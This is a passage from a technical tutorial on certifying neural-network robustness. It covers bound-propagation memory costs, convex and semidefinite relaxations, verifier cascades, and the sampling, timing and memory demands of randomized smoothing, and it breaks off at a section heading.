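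A verifier can also process a layer's neurons in groups. It propagates the rows for 1,000 neurons back to the input, records the two limits for each neuron and discards the rows. The full-width rows for one group take 0.6 GB, and 803 groups cover the layer. Grouping doesn't change the arithmetic or the bounds, but the groups run one after another and each reads the weights again. The run takes longer if the groups are too small to keep the accelerator busy. Grouping saves less memory in α-CROWN because gradient ascent reuses the intermediate results, which the verifier must store or recompute.

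Another option is to spread the work over several accelerators. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models. In weight sharding, each accelerator stores a share of every weight matrix, and the accelerators assemble the full matrix only while they need it. Tensor parallelism also divides the multiplications and the coefficient matrices. If a verifier holds $C$ coefficient matrices at once and uses $P$ accelerators, each accelerator stores roughly this many numbers at the peak:

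| Arrangement | Numbers stored | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | $(m+C)\,n^2$ | None |
| Weight sharding | $(m/P+1+C)\,n^2$ | None |
| Tensor parallelism | $(m+C)\,n^2/P$ | Looser in deeper networks |

With two accelerators, weight sharding reduced peak memory from 14.8 to 9.8 GB (34%) for four layers of width 8,192, and from 16.7 to 10.2 GB (39%) for eight layers of width 4,096. The bounds were identical to the last bit. For four layers, the formula predicts a saving of 12% to 20% when $C$ is between 1 and 4. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to overheads that the formula omits, so it works better as a cautious estimate than as a prediction. They found no worthwhile saving at widths of 1,024 or less.

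In branch and bound, the bottleneck is instead the memory for α-CROWN's slopes. α-CROWN can store a separate slope for every combination of neuron, bounded quantity and case in the batch, in arrays that Vorobyov and Ilyushin call α tensors. In a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the α tensors took about 1.5 GB. Sharding the weights slightly raised peak memory, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB. Reducing the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 cut the peak to 212 MB. The search then needs more rounds, since ten rounds covered 6,236 cases instead of 49,888, but the guarantee does not change. A larger image network had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of α tensors. Dividing the α tensors among accelerators would address this, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave it for future work.

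In early experiments with branch and bound, an apparent 27-fold advantage for weight sharding disappeared once the sharded and single-accelerator runs processed the same cases. The single-accelerator run had been enlarging its batches automatically, while the sharded run had that feature switched off, so the two did different amounts of work. Claims about memory or speed in branch and bound are therefore hard to judge without knowing whether both runs handled the same number of cases.

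Tensor parallelism gave the largest memory saving. For the network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory on each of two accelerators from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, the implementation replaces some CROWN ranges with interval ranges, because computing the CROWN ranges would require the accelerators to communicate at every step.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

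Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the cost of that substitution with a small matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y_1=x_1+x_2,\quad y_2=x_1-x_2.$$

If both inputs range from −1 to 1, then $y_1$ and $y_2$ each range from −2 to 2. Their sum is $2x_1$, which also ranges from −2 to 2. Interval propagation treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent and gets a range from −4 to 4, twice the true width.

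The error compounds. Applying this matrix ten times multiplies each input by 32, so the true range is −32 to 32, but the computed intervals double at every step and reach −1,024 to 1,024.

The same effect appeared in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's digit classifiers, which have 256 neurons per layer. They compared the limits from tensor parallelism with those from a single accelerator at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02:

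| Layers | Blocks divided between accelerators | Largest change in a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Below 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 792 |

All the bounds remained valid, but a lower bound that is too low by 792 is useless for certifying a digit classifier. This form of tensor parallelism suits wide, shallow networks, and weight sharding is better for deep ones.

CROWN's bounds also loosen with depth, because it replaces each unstable ReLU with lines. At $z=0$, the upper line lies $-lu/(u-l)$ above the true value. That gap is ½ for a range from −1 to 1, and 5 for one from −10 to 10. Wide ranges in one layer produce larger gaps and more unstable neurons, which widen the ranges in the next layer. In the three-neuron network, the gap of ½ at $h_3$ is multiplied by a weight of −2, which lowers the limit from 1 to 0.

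### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can't remove that gap. The lines $0$, $z$ and $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over the range. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of verifiers, all of which relax each neuron separately, can do no better than a linear program that uses the full triangle at every neuron. CROWN belongs to this family, as do several methods that look quite different from it.

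The fast methods might still have fallen well short of this limit, in which case a better algorithm could have closed much of the gap. To check, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly for networks of various sizes that they had trained in different ways on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions certified only slightly larger radii than a fast method already in use. A standard attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius to succeed.

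Part of that gap could come from the attack, which may miss smaller adversarial changes. Salman and colleagues also compared error rates with exact answers from a complete verifier, where available, and most of the gap remained with the linear programs. This is good evidence that the relaxation itself causes the looseness. The result does not apply to methods that split cases or relate neurons to one another.

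The three-neuron network shows that constraints relating neurons to each other can tighten the bound. For every input, $h_1+h_2\ge2h_3$, and adding this one constraint to the linear program raises the lower limit from 0 to 1, which certifies the answer at every radius. Useful constraints are hard to find because a layer of 200 neurons has 1.3 million groups of three. Verifiers that use such constraints select a small share of them. α,β-CROWN can also derive constraints from cases it has already closed during branch and bound.

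*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Its relaxation uses the neuron's individual inputs, while the triangle uses only their weighted sum. A fast algorithm based on this relaxation certified more than the best possible triangle method. The relaxation would not help in the three-neuron network, because $h_3$ has only one input.

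### The price of semidefinite methods

Semidefinite methods relate all the neurons to one another at once. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ satisfies

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h(h-z)=0,$$

and these conditions define it exactly. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) applied this idea to networks with several layers. It replaces every product of two values with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. The relaxed problem requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, a property that any matrix of true products has.

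Semidefinite relaxations can give very tight bounds. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proves that the certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explains why it is usually conservative for several layers. But the matrix has a row and a column for every input value and neuron, so a network with 10,000 of them needs a matrix with 100 million entries. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and accelerators.

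These methods matter most for ℓ2 certificates. α-CROWN builds its lines over a box of possible neuron inputs. When the true region is a Euclidean ball in $n$ dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For 10,000 neurons that is a factor of 100. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports these results for a fully connected digit classifier, on which attacks showed that no method could certify more than 54% of inputs:

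| Method | Inputs certified | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| Triangle linear program | 9% | 75 seconds |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| β-CROWN | 36% | 302 seconds |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | 18 minutes |

SDP-CROWN uses CROWN's backward procedure but derives its linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation over a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. A weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and the axis-aligned ellipsoid needed to enclose the tilted one can be much larger. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted ellipsoid. They also replace the eigenvalue condition, which takes a lot of computation to check, with one that an accelerator can check quickly. The bounds stay sound because the new condition is stricter.

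On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, the new method certified 39.5% of inputs in an average of 25 seconds. SDP-CROWN certified 9% in 8 seconds, and β-CROWN certified 12.5% in 122 seconds. With branch and bound, the new method certified 49% in 49 seconds, while attacks showed that at most 63.5% could be certified. An auditor who needs ℓ2 certificates from verification should therefore not rely on α-CROWN's default bounds.

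Verification time also depends on the number of classes, because semidefinite verifiers normally solve one problem for each rival class. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines these into one problem by adding a variable for each rival class. Together, these variables select the most dangerous class. The method also removes stable neurons from the matrix. On a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combined problem took 35 minutes per image. Solving the classes separately took almost 26 hours on the single image tested.

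The combined version is not always the better choice. On a digit classifier with 10 classes and 9 layers of 100 neurons, it certified 25 of 96 images in an average of 98 minutes each. A method that treats the classes separately and breaks the matrix into smaller ones certified 41 in about 9 minutes each. With layers of 200 neurons, the combined version certified 71 images to the other method's 56, but took more than five times as long.

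On CIFAR-100, Boyer and colleagues certified 121 of the 139 images that the network classified correctly, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001. The verifier succeeded on 87% of those images, but the certified accuracy is 12.1% because it is measured over all 1,000 images that the researchers started with.

### Choosing the order of methods

An attack should come before any verifier, since no sound method can certify an input for which the attack finds an adversarial example. The remaining inputs can go to a cheap verifier first, and to a more expensive one only if the cheap one fails. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call this a cascade. If verifier $i$ takes an average time $T_i$ and the verifiers before it have certified a share $q_{i-1}$ of the inputs, the average time per input is

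$$T_1+(1-q_1)\,T_2+(1-q_2)\,T_3+\dots$$

The cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers certifies. It is sound as long as each verifier is sound.

Maleki and colleagues tested a cascade that runs a semidefinite relaxation only on inputs that a linear relaxation fails to certify. They used small digit classifiers with 500 hidden neurons and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The semidefinite relaxation alone certified 88% of inputs and took 329 minutes per input. On a network where the linear relaxation certified 42% of inputs, the cascade reached the same 88% in 191 minutes per input. On a network trained to suit the linear relaxation, which certified 82%, the cascade took 59 minutes. The percentage of time saved matches the percentage of inputs that the linear relaxation certified, because Maleki and colleagues treat the linear relaxation's running time as negligible. Applying the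 semidefinite constraints in stages and skipping the least useful ones raised the largest time saving to 89.5%.

Running a faster verifier first saves time only if $T_1<q_1T_2$. On one CIFAR-10 network with a small Lipschitz constant, Chiu and colleagues' method certified 45% of inputs in 3.3 seconds each. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 36.5% in 0.2 seconds each, so running that first would lower the average time to about 2.3 seconds. α-CROWN certified 24.5% in 1.9 seconds each. Running it first would make the audit slower, because it would add 1.9 seconds per input and save an average of only 0.8 seconds (24.5% of 3.3). A trial on a few dozen inputs is enough to estimate these figures.

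Some audits ask many related questions about one image, for example whether the answer survives arbitrary changes to any three pixels. A verifier can then reuse parts of earlier proofs. It first finds a box of neuron values at some layer $k$ from which the rest of the network always gives the right answer. If the values for a later question fall inside that box, the proof is complete and the verifier skips the remaining layers. With $L$ layers and a share $\rho$ of the questions falling inside the box, the speedup is

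$$\frac{1}{1+\text{overhead}-\rho\,(L-k)/L}.$$

For seven layers, a box after the second and $\rho=0.8$, the speedup cannot exceed 2.3.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested this with 750,000 questions per network, drawn from ten images. Reusing boxes at fixed layers, as earlier work had done, made verification up to 14% slower on some networks, because few questions fell inside the boxes. A box has to allow for the unstable neurons of every question it covers, so it becomes too loose to certify if different questions make different neurons unstable.

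Their tool, FastCert, tests 200 questions per image and then chooses the layers or switches reuse off. It ran up to 2.10 times as fast as verification without reuse, and on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed-layer method. A conference abstract by Das and colleagues gives that average as 1.3, but the full paper gives 1.13. Reuse does not weaken the guarantee. However, the method works only within a single image, so it does not speed up an ordinary audit with one question about each of 10,000 different images.

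Whichever methods an auditor uses, some inputs will remain uncertified, for reasons that call for different responses:

| Outcome | What happened | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The run finished, but its lower limit is zero or less | A tighter method, case splitting or a smaller radius |
| Out of time | The run stopped with some cases still open | More time, a faster machine or tighter bounds |
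| Out of memory | The run stopped before it could compute the bounds | Smaller batches, groups of neurons or weight sharding |

Running the same method on a larger machine may well produce a certificate after a memory failure, but it cannot turn "unknown" into one, because the bound will be the same. Certified accuracy counts an input as uncertified whether the cause is a fragile network, a loose method or a small machine, so an audit should list the three outcomes separately.

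Solver failures can also make a method certify fewer inputs than it could. In one of Maleki and colleagues' experiments, the linear relaxation certified 14% of inputs, the semidefinite one 22% and the cascade 36%, so the two relaxations had no certified input in common. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter and in principle should have certified every input that the linear one did, but its solver often failed to reach an answer.

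## How many samples randomized smoothing needs

Randomized smoothing only runs the network and needs no bounds on its layers, so it works with any architecture. Its running time is roughly the number of noisy copies of the input multiplied by the time of one forward pass. The number of copies depends on the radius, the noise level and the confidence the auditor wants.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

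With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate of the input, the smoothed classifier $g$ built from a base classifier $f$ is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose the most likely class, A, has probability $p>\tfrac12$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then returns A everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

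$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If $p=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28, and noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The proof asks how many votes A can lose when an attacker shifts the input by δ, given only that A had a share $p$ before the shift. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the classifier that loses the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from $x$, so that a share $p$ of the noisy copies falls on A's side. After the shift, the share is

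$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above ½ as long as the shift is shorter than $R$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes.

The two-neuron network from the first section has a straight boundary near the input (3, 1). With σ = 1, the network outputs A for about 92.1% of noisy copies of this input, and the theorem gives a radius of 1.41, which equals the exact radius.

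For networks with curved boundaries, the true radius can be larger than the certified radius $R$. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of inputs, and within twice the radius for 53%. No formula that uses only $p$ can certify more than $R$, because a classifier with a flat boundary and the same $p$ changes its prediction just beyond $R$. The theorem covers ℓ2 changes, and ℓ∞ guarantees require a further step.

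### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. With their usual settings, the procedure is:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify $n$ = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes $k$ for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline p$ on the candidate's probability that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
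4. If $\underline p$ is above ½, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which solves

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,\underline p^{\,j}(1-\underline p)^{n-j}=\alpha.$$

If the true probability were $\underline p$ or lower, $k$ or more votes would occur with probability at most α. The bound is valid for every $n$, even when nearly all votes agree and the usual normal approximation fails. Statistics libraries often return a two-sided interval, so getting this one-sided bound requires setting the error rate to 2α.

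In the two-neuron example, 9,208 votes out of 10,000 give a lower bound of 0.912 and a certified radius of 1.35.

A small first sample does not weaken the guarantee. If the procedure uses it to pick the wrong class, that class has a true probability of at most ½, so the procedure almost always abstains.

The procedure also assumes that all remaining votes could belong to a single rival. The full theorem uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$:

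$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, this gives a radius of 0.58σ, but the simpler procedure abstains however many samples it draws. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up, so the simplification tends to lose little. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) bounds the classes separately. The standard method for this divides α among all the classes, of which ImageNet has 1,000. The new method typically has to allow for only three to five classes and needs no additional passes.

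### Answering without certifying

Answering a query takes far fewer samples, because the operator only needs to know which class leads. The prediction procedure compares the two highest counts and tests whether two equally likely classes could plausibly have produced the gap. If 100 votes split between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 for the procedure to give an answer at α = 0.001.

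On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 samples and 110 seconds to compute a certificate. With 100 samples, the procedure predicted correctly on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 samples and 1% with 10,000.

A returned prediction matches $g$ with the stated confidence but comes without a certified radius. A prediction from few samples may also abstain on an input where $g$ is certified. In the two-neuron example, an attacker can move the input 1.3 toward the boundary and stay within the certified radius of 1.35. Class A still gets about 55% of the votes there, so $g$ returns A, but a prediction from 100 samples will nearly always abstain.

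### The ceiling that the sample count sets

When all $n$ votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to $\underline p^{\,n}=\alpha$. The largest radius that $n$ samples can certify is therefore

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

This limit applies even to a network that gives the same answer for every input. The table compares the limit with the typical result for the two-neuron example, at α = 0.001.

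| Samples | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if about 92.1% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.85σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.35σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.39σ |
| No limit | No limit | 1.41σ |

The first radius column grows very slowly. For large $n$, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ is about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, while the probability that a normal variable exceeds $t$ is about $e^{-t^2/2}/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

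$$\frac{t^2}{2}+\ln\!\left(t\sqrt{2\pi}\right)\approx\ln n-\ln\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

The terms $t^2/2$ and $\ln n$ dominate for very large $n$, so the ceiling grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times σ. This describes the growth but is a poor estimate of the value: for 100,000 samples it gives 4.80σ instead of 3.81σ. The exact minimum number of samples for a radius $r$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln\Phi(r/\sigma)}.$$

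It is 40 for a radius of 1σ, about 300 for 2σ, 5,100 for 3σ, 218,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ.

More noise increases the largest radius that a given number of samples can certify, but makes images harder to recognize. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, noise of σ = 0.25 gave the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, at 49%, with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, σ = 1 was best, with 12% certified and 44% ordinary accuracy.

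The ceiling on the certified radius also helps to check published results. Cohen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.91. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists the same 19% next to an ordinary accuracy of 44%, which is the accuracy at σ = 1, so Cohen and colleagues' table probably has the wrong noise level.

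### Where extra samples help

Inputs with $p$ just above ½ can also need many samples, for a different reason. The margin of error on a vote share near ½ is about $3.09/(2\sqrt n)$ at α = 0.001. The lower bound therefore typically clears ½ only when

$$n>\left(\frac{3.09}{2\,(p-\tfrac12)}\right)^2.$$

That is about 1,000 samples for $p=0.55$, 24,000 for $p=0.51$ and 2.4 million for $p=0.501$. Even with unlimited samples, the certified radius for an input with $p=0.51$ is only 0.025σ, so drawing more samples for such inputs hardly affects certified accuracy at a useful radius.

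For a target of 2σ, the lower bound on $p$ has to reach $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. An input typically passes with 10,000 samples if its true $p$ is above about 98.2%, and with 100,000 if it is above about 97.9%. The tenfold increase helps only inputs whose $p$ lies between those values.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that raising the sample count from 10,000 to 100,000 increased one ImageNet model's certified accuracy only slightly, from 62.6% to 63.0% at radius 0.5 and from 27.0% to 28.0% at radius 2. Ten thousand samples is a sensible default for an audit whose target radius is well below 3.2σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* also uses 10,000.

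Raising the confidence level increases the number of samples relatively little. For a given ceiling, the number needed grows only in proportion to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where α is the failure rate, so going from a failure rate of one in a thousand to one in a million doubles it. An auditor who wants 99.9% confidence that all certificates for 50,000 images are valid at once can divide α by 50,000, which takes about 2.6 times as many samples. *LipNeXt* objects that a lower failure rate requires significantly more samples, but the main computational burden is needing thousands of samples in the first place.

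### Measured times

Cohen and colleagues reported 110 seconds per image for a ResNet-50 on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 64 days on one card.

Newer hardware has not reduced the time much in published tests. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports 27 seconds per image, but on four V100 accelerators, which is 108 accelerator-seconds. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured 123.5 seconds on an A100 with ViT-B/16, an image classifier that needs roughly four times as much arithmetic per pass as ResNet-50. The table gives the times for 100,000 samples:

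| Measurement | Accelerator | GPU-seconds per ImageNet image | GPU-hours for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | 110 | 1,530 |
| *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* | V100 | 108 | 1,500 |
| Lei and colleagues, classical smoothing | A800 | 80 | 1,110 |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | 123.5 | 1,720 |

Software also affects certification time. Lei and colleagues certified an image with their own transformer in 53 seconds on the A800, and they attribute the speed advantage over classical smoothing to an optimized library. An auditor should therefore time a few thousand passes of the actual model, with the batch size and memory settings of the real run, and scale the result to the full number of samples.

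Small devices take much longer. On a Raspberry Pi 4, Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, took 33 seconds.

Certifying the usual test sample of 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours at 110 seconds per image. *LipNeXt* reports that most evaluations use 1,000 images or fewer.

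### Denoisers multiply the bill

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognizes noisy images. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet tests with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing correctly classified and certified 0.4% of images when the network had not been trained on noise, and 56.5% when it had.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. The two networks together form the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged, but each vote requires a pass through both.

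Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise at many different levels. Such a model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{a}$ with noise of variance $1-a$, where $a$ depends on the step in its noise schedule. They choose the step at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a}{a},$$

multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt a$, and run the denoiser once. For σ = 0.5, $a$ is 0.8. Their denoiser had 552 million parameters and their classifier 305 million, and neither needed further training. With 10,000 samples per image, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3 they certified 13.1%, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

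Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues found that this slowed classification and also made it less accurate, because each step adds new noise and the model fills in details that were not in the original image. A sampler that adds no noise between steps improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but ran the denoiser 35 times per image. It raised a stronger classifier's accuracy only from 50.8% to 54.0%.

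Lei and colleagues timed several of these methods on one A800 GPU, using 500 ImageNet images. DensePure and DiffSmooth are later methods that denoise over several steps or take several votes on each noisy copy. Lei and colleagues' own model, rRCM, learns similar internal representations for noisy and clean versions of an image, so a single network denoises and classifies in one pass.

| Method | Samples | Time per image | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 2 |
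|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical smoothing | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| One-pass diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 21.2% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 62.2% | 21.6% |
| DensePure, 1 vote | 10,000 | 17 min 8 s | 57.0% | 17.0% |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 18.4% |
| rRCM | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 27.0% |
| rRCM, deeper network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 32.6% |

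The one-pass denoiser took about 23 milliseconds per sample, 29 times as long as classical smoothing. DensePure with five votes took 13.5 times as long as the one-pass denoiser and scored 3.6 points higher at radius 0.5, but 2.8 points lower at radius 2. Based on these results, rRCM is the better choice for anyone who can train a new model. For others, the one-pass denoiser is a better starting point than the slower versions.

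Carlini and colleagues' one-pass denoiser certified 71.1% in their own test but 61.0% in Lei and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably comes from the classifier, because Lei and colleagues used one with an ordinary accuracy of 81.35% instead of 88.6%. Carlini and colleagues report a speed of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. Taken literally, that means more than four hours for 10,000 samples. If 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, a certificate takes about eight minutes, which is much closer to Lei and colleagues' measurement.

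### Mistakes that weaken or inflate a result

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the auditor chose the class before seeing the votes, so the sample used to select the class should not be reused to certify it. If two classes are exactly tied and the auditor tests whichever one leads in that sample, the chance of a false certificate can double from 0.001 to 0.002. A fresh sample prevents this, and the separate selection step adds only 100 passes to 100,000.

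The bound also assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the count is checked at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 votes, stopping at the first success, each check can have a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so the overall failure rate can approach 0.3%. With an exact tie and no limit on the number of checks, a false certificate is certain to appear eventually. Restarting a failed certification with new noise also raises the failure rate, to as much as about 1% after ten attempts. Early stopping is valid only with bounds designed for repeated checks.

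Accuracy at radius zero counts every correctly classified input with a lower bound above ½, however small its radius, so it does not measure robustness. With σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.501, for example, the radius is only 0.0006. Park and colleagues use radius zero for their main accuracy comparison between sampling and a trained network that predicts the vote shares in one pass. On CIFAR-10, they report 70.26% for the network and 70.88% for sampling, with an allowed failure rate of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001. The two methods perform similarly under these settings, but the comparison does not show how many inputs withstand a change of any particular size. Park and colleagues report some results for stricter failure rates separately.

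Drawing many samples does not make a certificate valid if the samples come from the wrong distribution. Lin and colleagues' faster method approximates the network's behavior under noise with a simple probability distribution, and draws 100,000 samples from that distribution instead of running the network. The Clopper–Pearson bound then covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. For ImageNet networks trained without noise, the method gives 67.0% certified accuracy at radius zero, while direct sampling gives 0.4%. Direct sampling measures the smoothed classifier itself, so if both figures describe the same network, most of the certificates counted in the 67.0% cannot be valid.

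## Fitting the sampling into memory and response time

Running the network on $n$ noisy copies of an input multiplies the computation by $n$. It multiplies the memory by $n$ only if the accelerator processes all the copies at once, which the certificate doesn't require. A smoothing program can generate one batch of noisy copies, run the network on it, add the predictions to a running count and discard the batch before starting the next.

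### A model of memory and time

For batches of $B$ copies,

$$\text{peak memory}\approx W+B\,a+S,\qquad \text{time}\approx\frac nB\,t(B).$$

$W$ is the memory for the weights, and $a$ is the memory for one copy's activations, the intermediate values the network holds while it runs. $S$ is the memory for stored results, and $t(B)$ is the time for one batch.

A 224-by-224 color image takes 0.6 MB at 4 bytes per value. Holding 100,000 noisy copies at once takes 60 GB before the network computes anything. If the copies are split into batches of 400, each batch takes 0.24 GB, and the run needs 250 batches. The program keeps only the class counts, which take about 8 KB for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

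Activations usually take more memory than the copies themselves. Each of ResNet-50's largest feature maps takes 3.2 MB. When memory use peaks, a standard implementation holds three arrays of that size: the input to a block of layers, the output of the block's last convolution and the normalized version of that output. Each copy therefore needs about 10 MB. The image classifier ViT-B/16 represents an image as 197 tokens and expands each to 3,072 values inside every block, which brings its memory use to about 6 MB per copy.

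| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Activations per copy | 10 MB | 6 MB |
| Weights and activations, batch of 400 | 4.1 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Weights and activations, 100,000 copies at once | 1,000 GB | 600 GB |

These figures are estimated from the layer sizes and leave out the working space that software libraries add. To measure $a$ on the actual system, an auditor can record peak memory at two batch sizes and divide the difference in memory by the difference in batch size. The auditor should switch off gradient tracking first, because otherwise the software saves nearly every layer's output for an unneeded backward pass, and ResNet-50 takes roughly 90 MB per copy instead of 10.

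Storing numbers in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the memory for weights and activations. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that compressing a network changes the model, so the guarantee may no longer hold. This applies to certificates computed before compression, but sampling the compressed network gives a valid new certificate.

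### When larger batches stop helping

Every batch has a fixed cost, for example for starting each layer's computation, and a cost for each copy. If these are $t_0$ and $c$, the total time is

$$\frac nB\,(t_0+cB)=n\left(c+\frac{t_0}{B}\right).$$

Larger batches reduce only the second term. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet timings give a rough idea of the time per copy and the fixed time per batch. Prediction with 100 copies took 1.5 milliseconds per copy, and certification with 100,000 copies took 1.1 milliseconds per copy. If the fixed time was negligible in the longer run, it was about 40 milliseconds per batch. The table uses these values to estimate the time for 100,000 copies.

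| Batch size | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 GB | 510 seconds |
| 100 | 1.1 GB | 150 seconds |
| 400 | 4.1 GB | 120 seconds |
| 1,600 | 16.1 GB | 113 seconds |

Beyond 400 copies, using four times the memory reduces the time by only 6%. This threshold varies between systems and is usually higher for faster accelerators because they finish each copy sooner.

Meeting a short deadline therefore requires more accelerators, each with its own weights and activations. By the same estimates, certifying an image with 10,000 copies takes 12 accelerators with a one-second deadline. With a deadline of 0.1 seconds, the fixed overhead takes up 40 of the 100 milliseconds, which leaves each accelerator time for only about 54 copies, so more than 180 accelerators are needed. Kumari and colleagues name autonomous vehicles and live video analysis as applications where the many passes are an obstacle.

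### When the program has to keep more than a vote

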